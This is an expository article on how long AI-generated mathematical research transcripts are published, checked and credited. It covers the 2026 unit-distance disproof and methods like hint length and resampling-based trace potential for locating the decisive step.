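# Finding and verifying the real contribution in long AI research transcripts

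## What AI research transcripts are and what laboratories publish of them

An AI research transcript is the whole record of an AI system's work on a research problem: people's prompts and replies, the text the system wrote while working, its calls to tools such as a code interpreter, and its drafts. Transcripts became a practical concern in 2026, when AI systems began to settle hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Some of the resulting proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, and their transcripts are even longer. Laboratories publish very little of this record. They usually release a finished paper, sometimes computer code that checks the proof, and sometimes a shortened account of the model's thinking.

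Most of the cases come from mathematics, because its problems are precise and other people or a computer can check a proof from start to finish.

### How a reasoning model works on a problem

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Given a conjecture, it may restate the question, try small cases, propose an intermediate claim, find that the claim fails, then go back and try something else, for as long as its computing budget lasts. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model that can also run code or look things up, and decides for itself what to do next, is called an agent. A laboratory can set one agent or thousands on the same problem.

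Traces can be long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a typical result in OpenAI's October 2026 release took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens of computing. At the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens, the low end is about 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*, though not all of it need be a single line of thought.

The programmer Ronacher (2026) notes in *What Is Reasoning* that companies usually hide reasoning traces from users of commercial models, while open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) show them. He finds the visible traces long and confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally read.

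### Proofs, lemmas and proof assistants

A proof is an argument that derives a statement step by step from axioms and established results. For example, we can prove that the square of an odd number is odd by writing the number as 2k + 1. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and so is also odd. A lemma is a smaller statement proved on the way to a larger one. A long proof may need dozens of lemmas, and often most of them are routine.

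An open problem is a question with no known answer. In practice, a problem is called "open" when the keeper of some list knows of no answer, though someone else may already have solved it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years earlier without the site recording it.

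A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs mechanically. The one most mathematicians use is Lean, which is also a programming language. De Moura (2026), its chief architect, demonstrates it in *Lean* with the odd-square theorem. The user defines "odd", states the theorem, and writes the steps that prove it, all in the same language. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the result. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization. It goes faster when the definitions already exist, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this as his main reason for choosing Lean, whose library, Mathlib, already holds a large body of verified mathematics.

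Mathematicians had a use for formalization before AI systems wrote proofs. No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so people tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Formalization eases it because a reader can build on a checked result wherever it appeared, even if it came from an anonymous model with no reputation.

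### Five kinds of document

A piece of AI research can leave behind five quite different documents, and press coverage often runs them together.

The raw trace is the unedited working. A rewritten trace is a version that a person or model has since abridged, summarised or narrated. The manuscript is a conventional paper with theorems, proofs and references. It presents the argument in a logical order, which may differ from the order of discovery, and several people or models may have worked on it. For its entries to First Proof, a set of research problems meant to test AI systems, OpenAI had its model go back and forth with ChatGPT on verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people then chose the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

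The fourth kind is Lean code, which a computer can check but few people enjoy reading. It does not have to follow the manuscript. The fifth kind is a human exposition, in which mathematicians who understand the argument explain it to others. It takes the most expert time and is the rarest kind among the 2026 results.

### Three releases by OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company published nearly the full set of materials: the proof, "an abridged version" of the model's chain of thought, and a companion paper by outside mathematicians, who had checked the proof before the announcement and now explained and assessed it. Lean code came later. According to a mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian-links,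 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on June 26 that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalization.

The August release reversed that order, including the Lean code from the start but no human exposition. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of a model named Astra on ten long-standing problems, in fields from sphere packing to group theory. People worked with the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, which total 249 pages according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. The model then formalized each argument in Lean. A file in the repository lists twelve main results, with the name of each one's Lean statement and the axioms it uses. A post on noze's company blog, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, points out that this file gives the review status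 as "agent-reviewed", so peer review had not started.

For each of the ten solutions, OpenAI also released what it called "a model's narration of its thinking process". The programmer Willison (2026) describes this as a model-written PDF that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from traces the company did not publish. He thought the release decently transparent but also wanted to see the prompts and know how many problems the model had failed on. The only figure in circulation was a rumour, passed on by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), that the team had tried something like 500 problems. Willison read OpenAI's $2,000 figure as the maximum cost per problem, but OpenAI gave it as the rough total for finding all ten solutions.

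OpenAI disclosed more of these numbers in October, when the output was far larger. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so roughly one in eleven led to a posted manuscript. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

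*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Exceptions to this procedure included a 199-page paper that narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. A month earlier, OpenAI had used some 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

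The manuscripts also depend on one another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers (whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions) is 62 pages long. Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the same release, so checking it requires reading three papers.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers in the October release came with some Lean code. That figure includes papers whose code proves only an intermediate result. In the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, the code proves a corollary but not the headline theorem. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), relaying a report by The Verge, gives OpenAI's count of papers with formalized top-line results as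 300 out of 719 (the 722 less three withdrawals), or about 42%. Xena's percentage amounts to about 325 papers, some 25 more than OpenAI's count. Xena gives a higher number of cases where the code doesn't prove the main result, around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code. The counts don't reconcile exactly, perhaps because they use different units and because OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations.

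In early December, OpenAI added six papers to the repository on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean code proves that a counterexample exists, using a different method from the lead manuscript's, while the papers derive infinitely many counterexamples.

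### What a rewritten trace can show

For ten of the 372 October problems, OpenAI published the prompts and an account of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues call the label "reasoning traces" spurious because, they write, each account is a compressed summary of the model's attempts at a problem. OpenAI's own announcement uses the more accurate word "summaries". The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use these documents as evidence, because a summary is written after the work instead of recording it as a trace would.

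A summary is still useful. It can point a reader to the idea its writer thought important, and the reader can then check in the manuscript whether the proof depends on that idea. It may also mention approaches that failed, which manuscripts almost never do. The correctness of any mathematics in it does not depend on who wrote it or how late they wrote it.

A summary may not show how the model found the proof. The construction it presents as the turning point may have come in the first few thousand tokens, before the model spent a million on a lemma that the summary covers in one line. The model may have tried forty constructions and kept the one that worked. Or it may have recalled the idea from a published paper and named the paper in the raw trace, but the rewriting dropped the citation. A summary without a citation is therefore poor evidence that the idea was new. When a model writes the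 narration, as in August, that account also needs checking, and nobody outside the company can compare it with the raw trace.

Selection adds to this, because from ten summaries out of 372, readers can learn little about the other 362 and nothing about the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress. Publishing the raw traces would fix much of this, but not all, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that went into its answer.

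### Finding, checking and crediting

Whoever receives such a bundle has to find the key step, check that it holds, and say who should get the credit, and doing one of these does not accomplish the others. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate, so the checking was well advanced. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her, and she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She could see that it rested on a strange new code (a scheme for encoding information) with a recursive construction. But she had to ask a model what one central component was supposed to do, and the model pieced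 the answer together from claims all over the paper. She also found the citations often irrelevant, which makes it hard to tell what the proof owes to earlier researchers.

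## What counts as the contribution in a proof

The contribution of a long proof is the set of steps that are both correct and new, and its size depends on how hard those steps were to find and how consequential they are. People often confuse these four properties. A step is correct if it follows from what comes before it, and new if nobody had published it. It is hard to find if capable people or models would need a lot of time or luck to think of it. It is consequential if the theorem fails without it or if other results go on to use it.

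A step in a proof can be correct and new without being necessary. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) needed to know that certain numbers cannot lie too close to 1. They could have quoted a fairly complicated result by Andrzej Schinzel, but they used an elementary argument of a few lines that GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. The argument is correct and may well be new, but the theorem did not depend on it. Other proofs depend entirely on a step that is decades old.

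OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture contains both kinds of step, and several mathematicians have since taken it apart in print.

### The problem and Erdős's grid

Among n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some of its diagonals had length 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives two examples. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4, because 25 equals 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 equals 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

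The number 65 gives many neighbours because of how it factorises. We can treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Since a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi), writing 65 as a sum of two squares means factorising it in this way. The primes split as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Picking one factor from each pair gives four products, and multiplying each by 1, −1, i or −i gives the 16 neighbours. Every further prime of the right kind (one more than a multiple of 4) doubles the number of neighbours, but it also makes the distance longer relative to the spacing, so the grid needs more points.

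Erdős balanced these two effects and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for a constant c. The bonus c/log log n shrinks to zero, though extremely slowly, because log log n tends to infinity. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. The best upper bound, which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984, is about n^(4/3), far above the grid's count. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to OpenAI's announcement, Thomas Bloom recalls that Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

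### Letting the degree grow

OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of the fractions, some extra numbers such as i or √3, and everything arithmetic can make from them. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one element. With i alone the degree is 2. With i and √3 a typical element is a + bi + c√3 + di√3, so the degree is 4. The "integers" of such a field form a grid in a space with as many dimensions as the degree, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives a set of points. A high degree helps because a suitable ordinary prime splits into D factors in a field of degree D. These factors form D/2 pairs, so a single prime gives 2^(D/2) choices, compared with two in the Gaussian integers.

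*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, reduces the idea to a rough calculation. Take t primes, each of size about T, in a field of degree D. Choosing one factor from every pair gives each point about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours, and the construction uses about n = T^(Dt/2) points. The number of unit distances is therefore about n^(1 + log 2/log T), and the exponent doesn't depend on D. If we fix the field, we can only make n large by using more primes, so T has to grow and log 2/log T shrinks to zero, as it did for Erdős. If we instead fix the primes and let D grow, n grows while log 2/log T stays constant.

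This calculation is too optimistic, because numbers in these fields may factorise in more than one way. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the discriminant measures how thinly the field's integers are spread. Both tend to grow with the degree and could cancel the gain. The proof avoids this by using Golod and Shafarevich's construction of an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one before, whose discriminants grow only exponentially with the degree. This also limits the growth of the class numbers.

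In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the prime 101 splits completely at every level of the tower. They form many products of its factors and sort them into classes. There are far more products than classes, which are counted by the class number, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains many products. Comparing two products in the same class yields an actual number in the field, and dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives a number of length 1. These numbers of length 1 supply the unit distances.

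OpenAI's proof established that a fixed bonus exists without computing it. The simplified proof gives 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is so small that n needs about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reaches 2. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the bonus to 0.014114, for which 22 digits are enough. By July the record was about 0.0358, according to Tao's post. The tracker page *Erdős unit distance exponent* cites another result by Sawin that limits this general method to about 0.243, compared with a possible maximum of 1/3.

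Any positive bonus refutes the conjecture, so the tiny one was enough without the larger one. Sawin's improvement is a separate contribution. It keeps the basic strategy of OpenAI's proof but tightens each step. For example, it lets the primes split partially instead of completely, which makes suitable towers much easier to build.

### Which steps were new

Alon and colleagues trace much of the argument to earlier work. The pigeonhole step resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used, after a suggestion by Michel and Soundararajan, to bound parts of class groups. The towers come from Golod and Shafarevich. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already shown how to make infinitely many primes split in such a tower, and others had used these towers to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. Alon and colleagues write that building the towers, the most technical part of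 the proof, is "not the novel part of the argument", but they do describe letting the degree go to infinity as novel. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the paper's nine authors, complains that the model's manuscript does not properly cite the related work.

Some of the model's choices were correct but unnecessary. It built its towers from extensions of degree 3, although degree 2 is slightly simpler. The reason is unclear, but the model mentions possible "nuisances" with degree 2 in one line of its reasoning trace. It also arranged for a large set of primes to split, when Sawin noticed on reading the proof that one prime is enough. A reader who took the most intricate passages to be the contribution would have spent a long time on these choices.

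Even the Golod–Shafarevich towers are less central than they look. Anthropic's Mythos model found a construction that replaces them with fields generated by square roots of ordinary primes but still lets the degree of the fields grow. It gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances, which beats Erdős's grid but falls short of a fixed increase in the exponent. Tao's post suggests that someone could easily have found this construction first, as a fairly natural modification of the grid, and only later added the towers.

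Growing degree is also the idea that other mathematicians picked up. The sum-product conjecture says that a finite set A of numbers must have nearly |A|² distinct pairwise sums or nearly |A|² distinct pairwise products. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Bloom and colleagues disproved it for real numbers using number fields of growing degree. They write that the unit-distance result inspired them to revisit this approach, and that they needed "far less number theoretic input". They kept the growing degree and the control of discriminants but did not need the splitting primes. By the test of consequence, growing degree has the best claim to be the main contribution.

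It is less certain how widely the approach will apply. In the companion paper, Bloom gives "a moderated yes" when asking whether the proof taught us something about discrete geometry. The proof shows that number theory is more relevant to the field than people suspected, but it brings no new geometric tools. Sawin describes serious obstacles to using the same approach for unit distances in three dimensions, or for the related problem of how few different distances n points can have.

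### Gowers's hint length

Difficulty is harder to assess than novelty because a literature search can't settle it. In his part of the companion paper, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes a measure he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a string of a million zeros has low complexity. Gowers replaces the program with a series of hints and the computer with an expert. A proof's difficulty is then roughly its hint length, the number of bits in the shortest series of hints that would let an expert rebuild it.

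Counting bits alone fails because an expert can replace any k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities. With unlimited time, every proof would have a hint length of zero. Gowers therefore suggests a score more like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof given the hint. A 10-bit hint then adds about a thousand to the score, and a 40-bit hint adds about a trillion. He admits that this still ignores the time an expert would spend exploring wrong hints. If abandoning a wrong hint takes as long as following the right one, the total is closer to 2^k × t.

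How much a hint contributes also depends on how surprising it is. Gowers imagines a book of standard hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might be the two one-bit entries. But "look for a counterexample" is worth much more than one bit to someone who is nearly sure the conjecture is true. In information theory, learning something you had given probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so an expert who thought Erdős had a 1 in 32 chance of being wrong would get five bits from the hint. Gowers gives no figure of his own, but says that he had thought about the problem a little and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

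For the unit-distance proof, Alon and colleagues print three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the norms of the prime ideals bounded.

Prime ideals are roughly the factors that ordinary primes split into, and the norm measures their size. So the last hint amounts to letting the degree grow while the primes stay small.

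Gowers thinks the advice to generalise would take a mathematician quite far. The best known construction is the grid, which is the Gaussian integers, and the obvious generalisation is to use the integers of another field containing i. He didn't know enough number theory to judge where an expert would get stuck after that, so he asked Sawin, who supplied the hint about growing degree. Sawin thought this hint would help a lot but probably would not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise, so a full list of hints might need more than three entries. Gowers still suspects the list is fairly short. Many of the other ideas were already in the literature, and an expert would need either no hint for them or just "look it up".

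### Why experts had passed over this route

Sawin explains in the companion paper why an expert could follow the advice to generalise and still give up. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one larger field and use more and more primes, but this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field you choose. Nothing in the calculation gives a sign that the field matters, so the expert sees no reason to try a sequence of fields.

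At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in families of fields whose degree stays bounded, and made no progress. He also thought of increasing the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. You have to decide how large the primes should be, how large a region to take and how much splitting to require, with little intuition to guide you.

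Bloom lists four conditions that the same good mathematician would have had to meet: spending significant time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, thinking other number fields worth a long exploration, and knowing enough class field theory to see that existing theorems would supply the towers. Gowers's hints cover the decision to attempt a disproof and the choice of number fields. Knowing the class field theory is part of being an expert. But hint length leaves out the time spent on the problem, because the hints are meant for an expert who is already working on it.

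Lack of attention may have been the main obstacle. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the companion paper's experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Daniel Litt similarly suggests that people had anchored on a wrong belief, or that the solution needed ideas from a field most of them did not know. He finds this uncomfortable because it suggests that specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results.

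According to a reader's comment on *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post by the computer scientist William Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, the published prompt called for the conjecture to be proved or disproved, so the model had no hint to look for a counterexample. Arul Shankar, a co-author of the companion paper, reports that most of the trace nevertheless goes into attempts at a counterexample. The model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas, then became methodical after a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". In an early passage of the trace OpenAI released, the model checks whether the exact wording of the conjecture leaves a loophole and finds none. In another passage, which the companion paper quotes, it writes that the enormous degree of some algebraic point sets may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

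Shankar concludes that the model has some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a liking for constructions. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert saw the original output, only an edited version of the trace. Editing can easily change how much of a text is about counterexamples, so his remark about proportions is weak evidence. The passage about degree is better evidence, at least that the idea appeared in the working, because it matches what the proof goes on to do. Gowers also cautions that a lot more thinking may lie behind each step the model wrote down.

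### How well the measure holds up

How long a hint needs to be depends on the expert. The hint about prime ideals of bounded norm would be nearly useless to a combinatorics specialist who has never seen a class field tower. OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he convinced himself fairly quickly that the proof was right.

It also depends on whether the expert is a person. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran what amounts to a hint experiment. He gave GPT-5.5 Pro the statement that the sum-product conjecture fails for real numbers, told it that the result had recently been proved, and asked it to plan, write and review a proof. Web search was off, and the model had come out before the first public proof. It produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials, and in the other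 it pointed out the gap it could not close. Trials averaged about 132,000 tokens of reasoning. All seven proofs start from number fields of growing degree, which the prompt did not mention.

This model did not need the hint about growing degree, and the one bit helped it a lot. Huang points out that even this bit could be dropped by asking for a proof in some runs and a disproof in others, which would take about twice the compute. That is Gowers's brute-force search with k = 1. But the prompt gave away more than one bit, because it also included the fact that mathematicians had accepted a proof, and nobody working on an open problem has that assurance. Huang contrasts his runs with a transcript published by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, in which the prompt included the unit-distance proof and an instruction for GPT-5.5 Pro to use the same approach. Huang calls that "a substantial mathematical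 hint".

There is similar evidence for the unit-distance problem itself. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's internal model solves it about half the time at its largest token budget, and that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got the weaker GPT-5.5 to solve it with a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that arrived at the same central architecture without internet access, in a run of 15 exploration rounds.

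Unlike Gowers's imagined expert, tests like these can be repeated and their successes counted. Potential, the probability that a model reaches the right answer from a given part of a trace, is based on the same idea. But the people who ran these later tests already knew that the problem had a solution within reach, and choosing such a problem is itself a hint.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Sawin proposed the hint about growing degree after reading the proof, when he knew which of many possible generalisations worked. Hints also tend to point to the tidiest version of an argument, and here mathematicians had already simplified the model's version. Bloom says his surprise faded when he learnt that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it was a natural generalisation of Erdős's grid. Tsimerman, who had tried the problem himself, warns that it is always tempting to call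 a finished proof obvious. An estimate made after the fact is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

Gowers applies his measure to one other proof. Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved the distinct-distances problem, which asks for a proof that n points must determine many different distances. They showed that there are always at least about n/log n. Gowers's hunch is that an expert would have needed a good deal more help to find their proof, because it combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem, but he says he is "speculating wildly". He had also at first misheard the news and believed that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, so it was "a big relief" to learn that it had found a counterexample. He has a stake in the answer, because a short hint sequence would justify that relief.

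Gasarch's post offers some independent support. Before Guth and Katz, other researchers had observed that existing techniques could never get past roughly n^(8/9) distances. The hint "look it up" therefore could not have been enough for the Guth–Katz proof, whereas the techniques for the unit-distance proof already existed. Gasarch also thinks the line between combining known ideas and inventing new ones is very thin. He notes that the obvious experiment, asking a model to find the Guth–Katz proof, would no longer work because the proof is already available to models. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the proof. Gowers did not expect the contrast to last. He bet that AI systems would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

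## Locating the decisive step in a reasoning trace

To find the step that led a reasoning trace to its solution, researchers use resampling. They cut the trace, discard everything after the cut, and have the same model continue from there many times. If 10 of 100 continuations reach the right answer from one cut and 90 of 100 do so from a slightly later one, the text between the cuts contains something the model rarely finds when it continues from the earlier cut. This resembles hint length, except that the hint is a piece of the trace, the model itself receives it, and a count of correct continuations replaces an expert's estimate.

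### The potential of a partial trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, apply this method to competition mathematics. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model ends with the correct answer when it continues from there. For a problem x, a partial trace c and a correct answer y*,

pot(c; x) = P(y = y* | x, c),

where y is the answer the model reaches. The exact value would require every possible continuation, so they run N continuations and take the share that end correctly. They use N = 128, which gives a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points. They also subtract the length of the partial trace from the model's limit of 32,000 tokens, so that a later cut doesn't give the model extra room to think.

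Before any reasoning, the potential is the model's ordinary success rate on the problem. It rises when the model gets past something it usually fails at, and falls when the model heads into a dead end. Where the potential stays flat, the model can reliably produce that text again, but it may still need the text to reach the answer. For example, a long multiplication may leave the potential unchanged even though the answer depends on it.

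The potential rises on average along successful traces. Suppose it is 50%, and the model is equally likely to take step A, which raises it to 80%, or step B, which lowers it to 20%. The average over all traces stays at 50%. But of the traces that end correctly, four in five went through A and one in five through B, so their average potential after the step is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. For those that went through B, the potential fell before it recovered. Bachmann and colleagues prove the general result with Bayes' rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The same theorem holds for gamblers' chances of winning if you look only at those who won, so a rising average is not in itself evidence of good reasoning.

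### The square root of 31·30·29·28 + 1

Bachmann and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem from the 1989 AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The problem asks for the square root of 31·30·29·28 + 1.

The quick solution is to multiply the outer two numbers and the inner two. This gives 31·28 = 868 and 30·29 = 870, which are the neighbours of 869. Their product is (869 − 1)(869 + 1) = 869² − 1, so adding 1 leaves 869² and the answer is 869. The same trick works for any four consecutive numbers, because n(n + 3) and (n + 1)(n + 2) always differ by 2:

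n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

For a model that is bad at long arithmetic, the potential should stay low while the model tries to multiply everything out, jump when it pairs the numbers or writes down the identity, and stay high through the last line. This is a prediction, since the paper gives no measured curve for the problem. A model that multiplies reliably would get 755,161, take the square root, and succeed nearly every time without the trick, so its curve would be flat from the start, even for a trace that contains the identity. Whether a step is decisive therefore depends on the model or reader.

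### What the measured curves look like

For the measurements, Bachmann and colleagues generated 128 responses to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with each of six models. They kept the correct responses, left out problems that a model always solved, and divided each trace into 20 chunks. They then counted the traces with each of four features:

- An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points from one chunk to the next, not counting the end of the trace.
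- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, over any number of chunks.
- A late spike means that the potential was still below 5% just before the end, so the model probably guessed.
- A monotone trace never falls by more than 10 points from one chunk to the next.

| Model | Reasoning model | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
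| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama3.1-8B | no | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama3.1-70B | no | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

(The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

Between about a third and two thirds of the successful traces have at least one sharp jump, which fits the idea that a problem's difficulty is concentrated in a few places. The share is lower on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, at 19–30%. This difference partly follows from how a sharp jump is defined, because a potential that stays above 60% cannot rise by 40 points.

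Some of the paper's generalisations go further than its table supports. The text gives the share of monotone traces as about half, but no model exceeds 45%. It also describes tangents as more common in reasoning models, yet Llama3.1-70B has more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B. The monotone figures are also probably too low. If a trace's true potential stayed at 50% throughout, noise in the estimates from 128 continuations would make it fail the monotonicity test more often than not.

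The late spikes show that a correct answer can follow reasoning that does not support it. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without raising its potential, then gave the correct answer, "80", and wrote that nothing before supported it. A fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces follow this pattern. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own checks, since a correct final answer does not establish that every step before it was valid.

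Jumps can also occur at steps that no mathematician would call an idea. On an optimisation problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B's potential fell when it tried a standard inequality that turned out to be too weak. It recovered when the model noticed a symmetry between two of the sides, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The final jump came at some simple arithmetic, although the model had just done harder arithmetic without trouble. In another trace, the last jump came at the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model kept calculating and got the values wrong, so Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the word made it write out concrete values. A jump therefore marks where this model was likely to fail, and somebody who knows the mathematics still has to decide whether the reason is interesting.

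### Giving part of a trace to another model

Bachmann and colleagues also tested whether one model can use another's partial trace. They had the small Qwen3-0.6B continue from the opening portions of AIME 2025 traces by Qwen3-32B or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Its accuracy rose quickly as the portions got longer, and the first 20% of a trace was enough for it to solve some problems it had failed before. Traces from its own model family helped more, but GPT-OSS-20B's quite different traces also helped.

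This is good evidence that the text contains ideas other readers can use, but weaker evidence for a single decisive idea, because 20% of a long trace can contain many ideas. Reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer early and then keep exploring alternatives, so a few of those openings may have included most of the solution.

In a second test, two older Qwen2.5 models received the opening of the clean solution that the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote after it had finished thinking, and their accuracy also rose. Although a solution written afterwards is a better hint than the raw trace, it is weaker evidence of how the model found the answer. The same is true of the rewritten traces that laboratories publish.

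### Thought anchors, fork tokens and clusters

The earlier paper *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled one sentence at a time. It used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of 10 problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For every sentence, it compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that started just before it. A sentence's importance is how much the two sets of final answers differ, whether or not the answers are right.

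Bogdan and colleagues added a filter to this comparison. If the model tends to rephrase the same sentence, the two sets of continuations will look alike, and even a crucial sentence will seem unimportant. They therefore compared only with continuations in which the replacement sentence meant something different. By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt and backtrack matter more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

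One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 (0110) loses its leading zero. The model's chance of success falls from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rises sharply at the thirteenth, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. It gets 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, and only much later works out that the leading zero caused the discrepancy. An older test, which interrupts the model and asks for an immediate answer, doesn't detect the thirteenth sentence's importance, because at that point the model has a good plan but no result.

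The decisive step here is a decision to do a routine calculation. The explanation a teacher would emphasise comes more than fifty sentences later, and someone who reads only a polished solution would probably pick it as the decisive step.

Eric Bigelow and colleagues, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2025), searched at an even finer scale for fork tokens, single tokens whose choice sends the model towards a different outcome. You can also work at a larger scale by collecting hundreds of traces on one problem and grouping the steps that mean the same thing. Each trace becomes a path through a shared graph, and you can check whether the successful paths all pass through one step. Huang's runs on the sum-product conjecture are a small example, since all seven correct proofs started from number fields of growing degree. But there was only one failed run to compare them with, so we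 can't tell whether that starting point separated success from failure.

### Picking out the step by reading

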